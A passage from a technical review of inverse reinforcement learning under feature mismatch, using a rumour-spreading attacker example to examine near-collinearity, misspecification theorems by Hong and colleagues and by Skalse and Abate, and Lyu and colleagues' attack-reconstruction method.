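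Zolnouri and Cayci add a constant ζ to every eigenvalue of the covariance, which gives even the weakest direction some weight in the norm. But if the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, their bound still gives no useful guarantee in that direction. Converted to an ordinary length, the bound is at least twice the maximum length they allow for the weights, and two weight vectors within that limit can never be farther apart than twice the maximum.

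*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the sampling error of a maximum-likelihood reward in the same kind of norm, so poorly covered directions are a problem even with exact features. In the example, a platform with exact features and 10,000 captured choices would still have a standard error of about 0.2 on each weight. More data would eventually shrink that error, but misreading 1.1 as 1.05 moves each weight by 1 no matter how many choices the platform captures.

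### Near-collinearity

The weights move so far because P and Q have nearly proportional features. Influence and activity rise together from the reference account to P and Q, and only Q's extra 0.1 of activity separates the effects of the two features. Features that almost satisfy a fixed linear relation like this are called nearly collinear.

A standard measure of the problem is the condition number of the matrix whose rows are the two accounts' features. It is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, divided by the smallest, and it limits how much solving the equations can magnify a small relative error. For the true features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the condition number is about 42.

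We can isolate the effect by changing only the accounts. Suppose P has features (2, 0) and Q has (0, 2.1). With θ* = (1, 1), the rewards are again 2 and 2.1, so the attacker makes the same choices as before. The condition number is now 1.05. If the platform reads Q's activity 0.05 too low, at 2.05, it fits weights of (1, 1.02), and if it reads the activity 0.11 too low, at 1.99, it fits (1, 1.06). With the original accounts, errors of the same size produced weights of (0, 2) and (12, −10).

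The original example therefore shows that the fitted weights are sensitive to feature errors even though the reward is not. P and Q have similar features and similar rewards, but a slight misreading still changes the fitted weights a lot.

Near-collinearity also shows the limits of results about when IRL can recover a reward in principle. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a linear reward can be recovered under certain conditions, including linear independence of the features. Influence and activity meet this condition in the first version of the example because of Q's extra 0.1, and IRL would recover (1, 1) from exact features and unlimited data. But the condition is either met or not, so it doesn't distinguish barely independent features from well-separated ones.

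The features that Lyu and colleagues use for rumour attacks are probably nearly collinear in places. They include the average, maximum and minimum influence of a community's authors, which are equal if the community has one author. They also include the shares of messages, authors, retweeters and comments among a community's nodes. If every node belongs to exactly one of these groups, the four shares add up to 1 in every community. Adding the same amount to all four weights would then raise every community's reward equally and leave the choice probabilities unchanged. But Lyu and colleagues report no correlations between their features, so it is unknown how close the full set is to being collinear.

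### When the first-order formula understates the shift

The formula for δ assumes that the errors are small. If they are small enough, it makes no difference whether Σ describes the defender's features or the attacker's. The errors in the example are not that small, because the choice of Σ changes the result a lot.

Suppose an analyst wants to know in advance how much damage a misreading of 0.05 could do. The natural starting point is the correct fit, with Σ and the covariance calculated from the true features. The regression then looks for a δ that gives P no extra reward and gives Q an extra 0.05:

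δ₁ + δ₂ = 0
δ₁ + 1.1δ₂ = 0.05

The solution is δ = (−0.5, 0.5), so the formula predicts weights of (0.5, 1.5). The actual fit is (0, 2), which is twice as far from the true weights.

The prediction is too small because it treats the features' spread as fixed. The misreading creates a reward error of 0.05, but it also halves the gap in activity between P and Q, from 0.1 to 0.05. This reduces λ_min from about 0.0011 to 0.000285, which makes the platform's weight fit nearly four times worse conditioned. If we use the surrogate features instead, the 1.1 in the second equation becomes 1.05, and the formula gives the exact answer, δ = (−1, 1). The formula is exact here only because two weights can reproduce both log-odds perfectly.

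For the reading of 0.99, the formula uses the true features to predict weights of (−0.1, 2.1), but the actual weights are (12, −10). It gets both signs wrong because the misreading has reversed the order of P and Q. When a misreading widens the gap between P and Q, the formula instead overstates the shift. For a reading of 1.15, it predicts (1.5, 0.5), but the actual weights are (1.33, 0.67). A local calculation is therefore reliable only when the feature errors are much smaller than the differences between the features' effects. Zolnouri and Cayci define separate covariances for the clean and the perturbed features because their proof has to allow for the same problem.

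### What happens with new actions

As in the earlier example of followers and comments, the platform's predictions fail only when the attacker encounters accounts where the two features no longer rise together.

The last two columns of the table show this. The true rewards are 2 for the account with features (2, 0) and 1.5 for the account with features (0, 1.5). Offered only these two, the attacker would choose the first about 62 per cent of the time. Under the weights (0, 2), the rewards are 0 and 3, so the platform expects the attacker to choose the first account only 5 per cent of the time. The weights (12, −10) get the order right, but they make the difference in reward so large that the platform would expect the attacker never to choose the second account.

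The weight error in the first case, δ = (−1, 1), changes the reward gap between two accounts by the difference in their values of activity minus influence. The platform reads the activities of Q and P as 0.05 apart, and their reward gap changes by only 0.05, exactly enough to cancel the misreading. The gap between the two new accounts changes by 3.5, or 70 times as much.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general version of this for an expert who moves to an environment with different dynamics. It bounds the loss from using the inferred reward there by the product of two factors. One measures the uncertainty left by the demonstrations, and the other is large when good behaviour in the new environment depends on directions about which the demonstrations carried little information. The paper assumes that the learner knows the right features,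 so its errors come mainly from limited data, but an error from feature mismatch causes loss along the same directions. Gleave and Toyer similarly note that rewards that fit the same demonstrations equally well may lead to different optimal policies, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

The failure also depends on how the platform measures the new accounts, which the calculation above assumed it does correctly. Suppose instead that it always records activity as the average of an account's true influence and true activity. It would then measure P and Q as (1, 1) and (1, 1.05), as before, and the new accounts as (2, 1) and (0, 0.75). With weights (0, 2), the new accounts' inferred rewards would be 2 and 1.5, which are correct. This mismatch is harmless because a fixed linear rule connects the two sets of features. The defender cannot tell from the captured attacks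 whether a misreading follows such a rule, because they involve only three accounts and are consistent with both possibilities.

### When small errors stay small

Small feature errors are amplified only when the features are spread unevenly, so the effect is weak when the available actions vary substantially in every combination of features, as in the version of the example with features (2, 0) and (0, 2.1).

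The large reward error is also absent when the platform misreads only features that the attacker ignores. Suppose the attacker cares only about influence, with θ* = (2, 0), and chooses among the original three accounts. Misreading Q's activity causes no reward error, because the attacker's weight on activity is zero. The fitted weights are exactly (2, 0) whether the platform reads Q's activity as 1.05 or 0.99.

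However, including a feature the attacker ignores can still make the inferred reward less accurate if that feature is nearly collinear with one that matters. Suppose this platform reads Q's activity correctly but records its influence as 1.05 instead of 1. It fits weights of (4, −2), so it doubles the weight on influence and infers a dislike of activity that the attacker doesn't have. If it had left activity out, it would have fitted a weight of about 1.93 on influence, much closer to the true weight of 2.

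An experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) suggests that redundant features are often tolerable in practice. In it, one agent (the leader) infers another's reward to influence its behaviour. The leader's average return was −131.84 with two added features whose true weights were zero, and −130.92 with five. Both results beat a baseline called "No-Influence". But each setup was run only three times, and the return measures the leader's performance, not the inferred weights, which may have changed without affecting it.

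Random errors spread over many actions are also less dangerous than the worked example might suggest. Suppose the platform sees hundreds of accounts whose activity equals their influence plus a small independent difference, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its activity readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, unrelated to anything else about the accounts. With θ* = (1, 1), the regression gives a weight on activity of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.8, and the weight on influence rises to 1.2. If the random errors are as large as the real differences, the weights on influence and activity are (1.5, 0.5). Larger errors move the weights closer to (2, 0) but never past it, because the errors also add to the spread of the surrogate features and so raise λ_min.

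The inferred weights reach values like (12, −10) only if the reward errors line up with the combination of features that varies least. Any misreading of Q's activity does this when there are only two attacks and a reference action, but with many actions the error has to be systematic. A platform could easily make such an error. For example, if the attacker cannot see the least active accounts, the platform's figures for average activity will be lower than the attacker's wherever such accounts are common, and averaging over more communities will not remove that pattern.

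## How large can the error be in theory?

In the three-account example, misreading one activity figure by 0.05 doubled one inferred weight and erased the other. Those accounts were picked to cause trouble, and a defender also needs to know how large the error can be in general. Two research groups have looked for general limits, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Hong and colleagues expect a nearly correct model of behaviour to give a nearly correct reward in most realistic cases. Skalse and Abate find that even a very slightly wrong model can give a badly wrong reward.

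Both pairs of results concern a learner who is wrong about how behaviour follows from reward. They don't cover features, so we first have to express feature mismatch as an error of that kind.

### Feature mismatch as a wrong model of behaviour

In Hong and colleagues' analysis, the agent's rule π*(a|s;θ) gives the probability that an agent with weights θ takes action a in state s, and π̃(a|s;θ) is the learner's guess at that rule. The learner picks the weights θ̃ that make the demonstrations most probable under π̃. The error is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² between those weights and the agent's true weights θ*.

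Feature mismatch fits this description if f and f′ have the same dimensions. The attacker chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(θᵀf′), while the defender assumes they are proportional to exp(θᵀf), with the same θ.

The distance between the rules is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π*/π̃) over the actions the agent takes. It is zero if the rules agree. Hong and colleagues use two versions. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all possible weights. The weighted divergence uses only the true weights θ* and averages over the states the agent visits.

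In the three-account example, the attacker has true weights (1, 1) and chooses the accounts 6.0, 44.6 and 49.3 per cent of the time. With the same weights but Q's activity misread as 1.05, the defender's model predicts 6.2, 45.7 and 48.1 per cent. The divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.0003, yet the fitted weights are (0, 2).

### The pessimistic theorem

Theorem 2 of Hong and colleagues covers problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. It states that for any learner's model, any dataset and any ε > 0, there is an agent whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but for which

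‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The right side is half the squared diameter of the set of possible weights, so the error is about as large as it can be. The error in the theorem does not come from unlucky data, because every observed action is the one the agent was most likely to take.

In the proof, we construct the agent after the data are observed. The learner fits θ̃ to these data, and we choose a θ* far from θ̃. For all weights except θ*, the agent behaves exactly as the learner's model assumes. Under θ*, the agent is much more likely than the model assumes to act within a tiny interval around each observed action. The data are therefore most probable under θ*, but the learner cannot tell this from its model. With n observed actions and intervals of width δ, the altered region has a total length of at most nδ, so we can make the divergence as small as we like by shrinking δ.

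The example has a single state and actions between 0 and 1. A reward weight near 1 favours high actions, and a weight near 0 favours low ones. The learner sees one action at the top of the range and infers a weight near 1. But the agent's weight is near 0, and agents with such weights irrationally overvalue a tiny region around the observed action by a factor of a billion.

The theorem's lower bound on the worst-case squared error, half the squared diameter, is slightly too high. If the weight lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25, but the theorem's bound is 0.5. By the triangle inequality, some possible θ* is always at least half a diameter from θ̃, so the correct bound is a quarter of the squared diameter. The corrected bound is almost as pessimistic.

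Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely in practice, and a feature mismatch could not produce it. A rumour spreader chooses from a finite list of links, so a change in its behaviour cannot be confined to an infinitesimal region. Raising the probability of one link from 1 to 30 per cent, and reducing the others in proportion, already produces a divergence of 0.78. The construction also requires behaviour to change abruptly at a single value of θ, whereas exp(θᵀf′) varies smoothly with θ. The large error in the three-account example has a different cause, which appears in the optimistic theorem.

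### The optimistic theorem

Theorem 3 adds a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires that, as θ moves in any direction, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (weighted divergence)

where E averages over datasets. If the model of behaviour improves, the guarantee on the reward improves in proportion.

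For a defender with unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Let L̃(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a|s;θ) over the attacker's choices, which θ̃ minimises. Because L̃ curves upwards at a rate of at least c,

(c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ L̃(θ*) − L̃(θ̃)
= (divergence of the model at θ*) − (divergence of the model at θ̃)

Here both divergences are measured from the attacker's actual behaviour. The subtracted divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the theorem. This version needs the condition only for the defender's model, while Hong and colleagues also assume it for the agent's rule. It also avoids a weak step in their proof, which treats actions the agent took under θ* as if an agent with weights θ̃ had taken them.

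When the model is linear, the curvature is the covariance matrix Σ of the surrogate features, so the constant c can be any lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ over the weights under consideration. For small feature errors, the divergence at θ* is about half of Var(θ*ᵀe), the variance of the reward error. Substituting this into the theorem gives ‖δ‖² ≤ Var(θ*ᵀe)/λ_min, which is the bound derived earlier for the fitted weights.

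The optimistic theorem is therefore weakest when the features are nearly collinear. In the three-account example, c is about 0.000285, which gives the same limit as before, 1.48. With the well-separated accounts, whose features are (2, 0) and (0, 2.1), the same misreading causes the same divergence of 0.0003, but c is about 0.12, so the theorem limits the error to 0.07. The actual error is 0.02.

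The constant c can also be zero because a state offers too few actions, regardless of how the defender measured the features. With m available actions, the features can vary in at most m − 1 directions. For example, if a state offers only two accounts and the defender uses two features, some combination of the features has the same value for both accounts, so c is zero. The published theorem requires the condition in every state, so it would give no bound here. The version above averages over states, so it can still give a bound if other states offer different pairs of accounts.

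c also falls when the attacker's preferences are very strong. If we multiply both its weights by five in the well-separated case, the attacker almost never chooses the reference account. We can then learn little from its choices except how it compares P with Q, and the smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.12 to about 0.00004.

The defender also can't calculate the whole bound from captured attacks. It can estimate c from its own features, but the divergence in the theorem depends on θ* and f′, which it doesn't know. It can measure how badly its fitted model predicts the attacks, which is the subtracted term in the derivation and was zero in the three-account example.

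If the attacker plans several steps ahead, the likelihood can fail to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up from the centre is optimal when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of moving up therefore falls and then rises again as the parameter increases. This cannot happen in the single-choice linear model, where the log-likelihood is always concave, though it may be almost flat.

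### What the experiments tested

To see whether realistic biases behave more like the pessimistic theorem or the optimistic one, Hong and colleagues ran experiments in two environments.

The first environment had three 8 × 4 grids. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and had a 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 3, and the learner had to infer this value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. A nearer "waypoint" trapped the agent but gave it a reward of 1 for the rest of the episode, while lava trapped it with no reward. The learner assumed that the agent was noisily optimal and had a discount factor of 0.98. The actual agent either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. Hong and colleagues calculated the visits to each state exactly, so there was no sampling noise.

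The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidate values between 0 and 1. In one test, the simulated agents misjudged the power of their sideways thrusters, and in another they had not finished learning the game. Each result was an average over ten datasets of 10,000 observations.

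For a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players of a version with discrete actions and trained one policy to imitate all of them. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The learner's model mixed this imitation policy with a near-optimal one, and the researchers gradually raised the imitation policy's share.

In all of these tests, the reward error increased with the divergence. In the grids and in the simulated-bias tests on Lunar Lander, it grew less than proportionally. A small divergence did not produce a very large error in any of the tests. With the human data, the error fell as the learner's model came closer to the players' behaviour.

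These results are encouraging about several human biases, but each experiment inferred only one parameter, so Σ is a single variance and two features cannot trade off against each other as influence and activity did. The experiments therefore could not have produced the kind of failure in the three-account example. The ranges also limited the error to at most 2 in the grids, where the true value was 3, and at most 1 in Lunar Lander.

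Hong and colleagues also derive explicit limits on the divergence for two of these biases. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the agent uses γ*, the weighted divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The limit for wrong beliefs about how actions change the state has the same form, and is also proportional to the size of the mistake. But the limits are loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 500. A model that simply guessed among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

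### Why the distance between two rewards can mislead

So far, the error has been the distance between two sets of weights. Skalse and Abate object that such distances indicate little about whether two rewards lead to similar behaviour. Doubling a reward changes no preference, but the plain distance between the original and doubled rewards can be arbitrarily large. A tiny reward and its negative are very close, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

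Their alternative starts from what demonstrations can reveal at all. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a combination of three changes:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole episode the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting state.
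- *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Maximum-entropy demonstrations cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution. They do determine the reward's scale, but only because the model treats the agent's level of randomness as known.

The STARC distance removes all three changes before comparing two rewards. It replaces each reward with the smallest version that shaping and redistribution can produce, then divides that version by its length. The distance is half the ordinary distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prefer it because it limits regret, the true reward lost by following the wrong reward function. If one policy is at least as good as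 another under the inferred reward, it can be worse under the true reward by at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range of achievable rewards. There is also a matching lower limit, so a large STARC distance always allows a substantial loss.

For a single choice, the smallest version of a reward is the reward minus its average over the available actions, so we can compute the STARC distance between the attacker's true reward and the rewards the platform inferred from its misreadings of Q's activity. The two new accounts introduced earlier have features (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), which the platform reads correctly.

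| Reading of 1.1 | Fitted weights | Length of weight error | STARC, three captured accounts | STARC, two new accounts | STARC, all five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.05 | (0, 2) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1.01 | (−8, 10) | 12.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | (12, −10) | 15.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The weights (0, 2) and (12, −10) are at very different plain distances from the true weights, but over all five accounts they are about equally uninformative. The choice of accounts matters even more than the choice of distance measure. Every inferred reward is perfect on the captured accounts, but (0, 2) is as wrong as a reward can be on the two new ones.

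The last row also shows that STARC doesn't measure the scale of the reward. The weights (12, −10) score a perfect 0 on the new pair because they rank the two accounts correctly, even though they greatly exaggerate the attacker's preference between them. To simulate attacks in realistic proportions, a defender needs the scale as well as the ranking.

### How much misspecification can IRL tolerate?

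With a distance in hand, Skalse and Abate can define what it means to tolerate a wrong model. Let B(R) be the policy that the learner's model predicts for a reward R, and G(R) the policy that an agent with that reward really follows. The model B is ε-robust to G if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever B(R₁) = G(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever B(R₁) = B(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
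3. B can produce every policy that G can produce.
4. B and G are not the same.

The first condition, which is the most important, requires any reward R₁ that the learner infers to explain the policy G(R₂) to be close to the true reward R₂. The second requires the method to work when its model is right, and the third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model.

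Their 2022 paper used a stricter standard, under which the inferred reward must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The maximum-entropy model can meet that standard when its assumption about how randomly the agent acts is wrong, but not when any other assumption is. If the learner needs only the optimal policies to be right, a related model, Boltzmann rationality, works for any agent that gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often. The two models are the same in the single-choice setting, so a defender that can fit any reward will at least identify the attacker's favourite action.

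The distance-based standard gives a more graded answer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the maximum-entropy model is ε-robust exactly to agents that behave as if they had altered their reward slightly before following the model. Not counting the three changes that preserve the ranking, the alteration can be at most about 2ε times the length of the reward's smallest version, for small ε. Their earlier paper gave half this limit because its calculation omitted the factor of one half in the STARC distance.

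A feature mismatch is an alteration of this kind, because an attacker with weights θ behaves like a model agent whose reward has changed from θᵀf to θᵀf′. Suppose the defender wants to recover θᵀf, the reward it would compute from the right weights, and reads Q's activity as 1.05. For weights of (1, 1), the STARC distance between the two rewards on the three captured accounts is only 0.01. But robustness has to hold for every possible attacker, and for weights of about (−1.07, 1) the distance is 0.28. That attacker likes activity and dislikes influence almost equally, so its rewards for the three accounts barely differ, and the same misreading is large relative to those differences.

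### Small changes in the observed policy

Skalse and Abate also consider an agent whose policy is always within a small distance δ of the model's prediction. They prove that IRL tolerates all such perturbations exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a small perturbation could make the learner confuse two very different rewards.

They then prove that no continuous model of behaviour meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The proof uses STARC to measure the distance between rewards, and ordinary distance or a similar measure for policies. It also assumes that the learner considers every reward of some fixed length.

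An example with two accounts shows why. One attacker assigns them rewards of 10.01 and 9.99, and another assigns 9.99 and 10.01. The attackers choose the first account 50.5 and 49.5 per cent of the time, respectively, so their policies are almost identical, but they rank the accounts in opposite order and the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. Requiring rewards to have a certain length does not help, because nearly all of the length here comes from a constant shared by both accounts, which does not affect the choice between them.

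The theorem has limited implications for a defender with a handful of features, because it assumes that every reward of any length is available, and this defender considers only rewards of the form θᵀf. If the weights cannot be too small or too large, and every combination of features varies across the available actions, then the rewards cannot become almost flat, and a small enough change in the policy can cause only a small change in the ranking. How small the policy change must be again depends on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. When features are nearly collinear, some weights of ordinary length produce almost flat rewards, and the theorem's conclusion nearly holds.

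### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate show that if the learner may infer any reward, any error in its assumed discount factor, however small, prevents ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect what happens next. Any error in the assumed transition probabilities, which describe how actions change the state, has the same effect. These results apply to maximum-entropy IRL and to essentially every model that discounts the future in the usual way.

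Their example for discounting also applies to rumour spreading. An attacker can post a rumour immediately or buy followers first. We can change any reward by adding 90 for buying followers and subtracting 100 for the post that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 at the time of purchase, so the changes cancel and the attacker behaves exactly as before. With a factor of 0.89, the loss is worth only 89, so buying followers first gains 1 in value. Using 9,000 and 10,000 instead would raise the gain to 100. A learner who assumes 0.9 cannot distinguish these rewards, and some of them rank the attacker's options completely differently under 0.89.

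Wrong transition probabilities cause similar errors through redistribution. Suppose that on a grid, a move to the right ends up directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward pays 1 for each of these outcomes, and another pays −1 for going directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves identically under either. If a move to the right actually always goes directly right, it earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

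The single-choice model of Lyu and colleagues gives future rewards no weight, so its discount factor is zero, which is far too low for an attacker who plans ahead. The theorem assumes discount factors above zero, but the same argument works at zero. The bonus for having already bought followers, discussed earlier, is an example.

### Where the two sets of results part

Hong and colleagues prove that the damage from a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the mistake, while Skalse and Abate show that the damage can be large however small the mistake is. Both results can hold because they allow the learner different sets of rewards. Potential shaping changes the reward but not the policy, so the log-likelihood is flat in that direction. If the learner's rewards include shaping, c is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The example with the followers moves the reward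 a long way in this flat direction. In the grid experiments, the learner could vary only the reward for reaching the goal, so its rewards could not include shaping.

Skalse and Abate (2022) acknowledge that their negative results might not hold if the set of possible rewards is smaller. For instance, if only a single transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount factor does no harm.

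In both of their 2024 papers, Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues:

- *The distance is wrong.* Plain distance between rewards does not show whether the rewards lead to similar behaviour. This is a fair objection if the defender wants to generate attacks, and Hong and colleagues themselves suggest better measures of reward similarity for future work. But an analyst who reads the weights as motives needs the weights to be right, and the distance between them measures that directly, as long as the features are in comparable units. It does count a harmless change of units as an error, which STARC would not.
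- *The best-fitting reward is rarely unique.* This is true of rewards in general, and Hong and colleagues assume uniqueness only to separate ambiguity from sensitivity. With linear features, a defender can check it. The weights are unique if no combination of features is constant across the available actions in every state.
- *Strong log-concavity is opaque.* Hong and colleagues do not establish when it holds in general. For a linear single-choice model, however, it is just a lower limit on the spread of the features, which the defender can calculate. This answers the criticism but may not reassure the defender, since the calculated value can be as small as 0.000285.

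STARC also depends on the environment, because it uses one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity left by a correct model is harmless while the environment stays the same, but that the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one. Hong and colleagues chose to measure weights partly because some new environment could always magnify a small disagreement between two rewards.

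### When the true reward is not among the candidates

In Skalse and Abate's framework, the learner may consider a restricted set of rewards, but that set must contain the true reward. A lossy surrogate breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of followers and comments, no single weight on followers reproduces the attacker's reward for every account.

A lossy surrogate usually breaks the third condition as well. Suppose two accounts have identical surrogate features, and the attacker chooses between them 70 to 30. The defender's model can only predict 50 to 50, so the attacker's policy is impossible under that model. Even a distorted surrogate with no missing features can fail this condition when there are more actions than weights. Maximum likelihood still returns the closest fit it can find in such cases, but the definition of ε-robustness does not cover it. Hong and colleagues' theorem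 does not cover a missing feature either, because it requires the same θ to make sense for both attacker and defender.

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must remain among the candidates. A defender who drops features to make Σ better conditioned risks excluding it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showing that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can produce a policy that is arbitrarily bad by the full reward.

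## Does the attack-reconstruction experiment show this sensitivity?

In theory, a small feature error can ruin the inferred reward or barely change it, depending on how the attacker's available actions vary, so experiments are needed to show which happens with attacks on a trained detector. Lyu and colleagues, who claimed in a 2024 paper that inferring an attacker's reward is sensitive to such errors, also tried to reconstruct four kinds of attack from a handful of captured examples. On one of their two data sets, the reconstruction worked best for the attacker whose features the defender shared, as the claim predicts. However, they never changed the defender's features while keeping the attacker fixed, and several of their other results suggest that something else caused the difference.

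### Where the claim comes from

The 2024 paper cites two earlier papers for the claim. The first, from 2022, introduced the rumour-spreading program AdRumor-RL. That paper's claim is about reward sensitivity, not the sensitivity of inferred weights.

Lyu and colleagues offered a plot as evidence that similar actions can bring very different returns. They used t-SNE to map the feature vectors of many attack steps on two social networks into two dimensions, and coloured each point by how much the step helped the attacker. Points with different colours lay close together, so the features predicted the reward poorly. But t-SNE distorts distances, so neighbours on the map may be far apart in the original features. The same figure shows that the average reward falls quickly during an attack. If the map combines early and late steps, as it seems to, two similar actions may earn different rewards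 only because one came later. In that case, the features leave out information that affects the reward, and the true reward need not change sharply between similar actions.

The 2022 paper cites Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020) for the idea that graph neural networks are sensitive to slight perturbations. Their paper, *Graph Neural Networks*, instead emphasises that these networks are stable under small deformations of the graph, and more stable than linear graph filters that can tell inputs apart equally well. A detector with this kind of stability can still fail when an attacker picks a link to fool it, as the attacks in both of Lyu and colleagues' papers demonstrate. So rumour detectors may well be sensitive, but this citation doesn't support that claim.

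The 2024 paper's second citation is to *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which is about controlling simulated robots from images. If heavy objects usually stand lower than light ones in the training data, a robot may learn to adjust its force to an object's height instead of its weight. Huang and colleagues reduce such correlations by reweighting the training samples. The problem resembles the earlier example of followers and comments, but the robots receive the true reward, so nobody has to infer it from another agent's behaviour or guess which features that agent used.

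A test in the 2022 paper is the closest either cited paper comes to replacing a feature extractor. Lyu and colleagues replaced AdRumor-RL's hand-made features with 64 numbers per node from a trained neural network, and the attack became far less effective. AdRumor-RL receives the true reward, so this test shows that features affect how well a program learns to attack, but not how they affect a reward that a defender infers.

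### How the defender reconstructs an attack

MoE-BiEntIRL, a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues, extends maximum-entropy IRL for single choices by adding a mixture of reward functions and two corrections for imprecise features.

The mixture is there because captured attacks may come from attackers with different aims. Each reward function k has its own weights θ_k, and a gate α_k(s) determines its share in state s. The probability of an action is

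p(a|s) = Σ_k α_k(s) exp(θ_kᵀf(s,a)) / Z_k(s)

The fit alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each reward function is to have produced each captured action. The second updates each θ_k with the usual gradient (observed minus expected features), weighting each action by that likelihood. A clustering algorithm estimates the number of reward functions, which is often below ten.

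The defender then trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning on the averaged reward, Σ_k α_k(s) θ_kᵀf(s,a). Even with perfect features, training on averaged rewards can produce different behaviour from a mixture of the original attackers. Suppose one attacker cares only about influence and another only about activity, each with a weight of 10, and the gate gives them equal shares. They can link to account A with features (1, 0), account B with (0, 1) or account C with (0.6, 0.6). The first attacker almost always picks A and the second almost always picks B. But the averaged reward is 5 for A and B and 6 for C, so the new attacker learns to pick C, which the original attackers rarely pick.

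To add a link, the program chooses a source community, a destination community and a pair of nodes. It describes these choices with the hand-made features of AdRumor-RL.

A social graph has too many possible links to include all of them in Z, so the method uses 100 alternatives for each captured action. It gives priority to alternatives that resemble the captured action, but excludes any whose cosine similarity to it is 0.8 or higher (vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1). In the earlier three-account example, P and Q have a similarity of 0.999, so the method would never compare them. It therefore avoids the comparisons in which a small misreading matters most, but those comparisons also contain the information that separates the weight on influence from the weight on activity.

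### The two corrections

Lyu and colleagues worried that errors in the features would accumulate as the program computed a reward from them and then a policy from the reward. In their conference slides, they describe this problem as similar features having very different true rewards, and they present both corrections as the solution.

The first correction, *precise sample guidance*, makes the new attacker replay captured actions and gives it the maximum reward for doing so. It does this in every second episode of the first 500, so in 250 of the 1,000 training episodes. The new attacker can therefore learn which actions to take without relying on the inferred reward. This probably makes its attacks stronger, so a strong attack doesn't show that the inferred reward was right.

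The second correction, the *bidirectional update*, also changes the reward weights. During the replays, it moves the inferred reward of each captured action towards the highest reward seen so far. The update still represents the captured action by its surrogate features f(s,a), so it can only move the weights along that vector.

In the three-account example, misreading Q's activity as 1.05 produced a weight error of (−1, 1). If Q is the captured action, the update moves the weights along Q's recorded features, (1, 1.05), which is almost at right angles to the error. The update would therefore remove very little of the error. The same is likely whenever the features are nearly collinear, because the error then lies mostly in a direction along which the recorded features hardly vary.

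### What the experiment found

Lyu and colleagues used two data sets. The Weibo graph has 10,280 nodes and 1,538 rumours, and the Pheme graph, from posts about the unrest in Ferguson, has 2,708 nodes and 284 rumours. In the training data, the attackers controlled 20 per cent of the authors along with their messages. The detector was a two-layer graph neural network.

The experiment included four attacks:

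- *AdRumor-RL* learns by reinforcement learning and scores links with a linear function of the same features that the defender uses.
- *PR-BCD* has full access to the detector and optimises the added links against it.
- *PageRank* follows a rule that links influential users and messages.
- *GC-RWCS* gives each message an importance score and links the highest-scoring messages to influential users.

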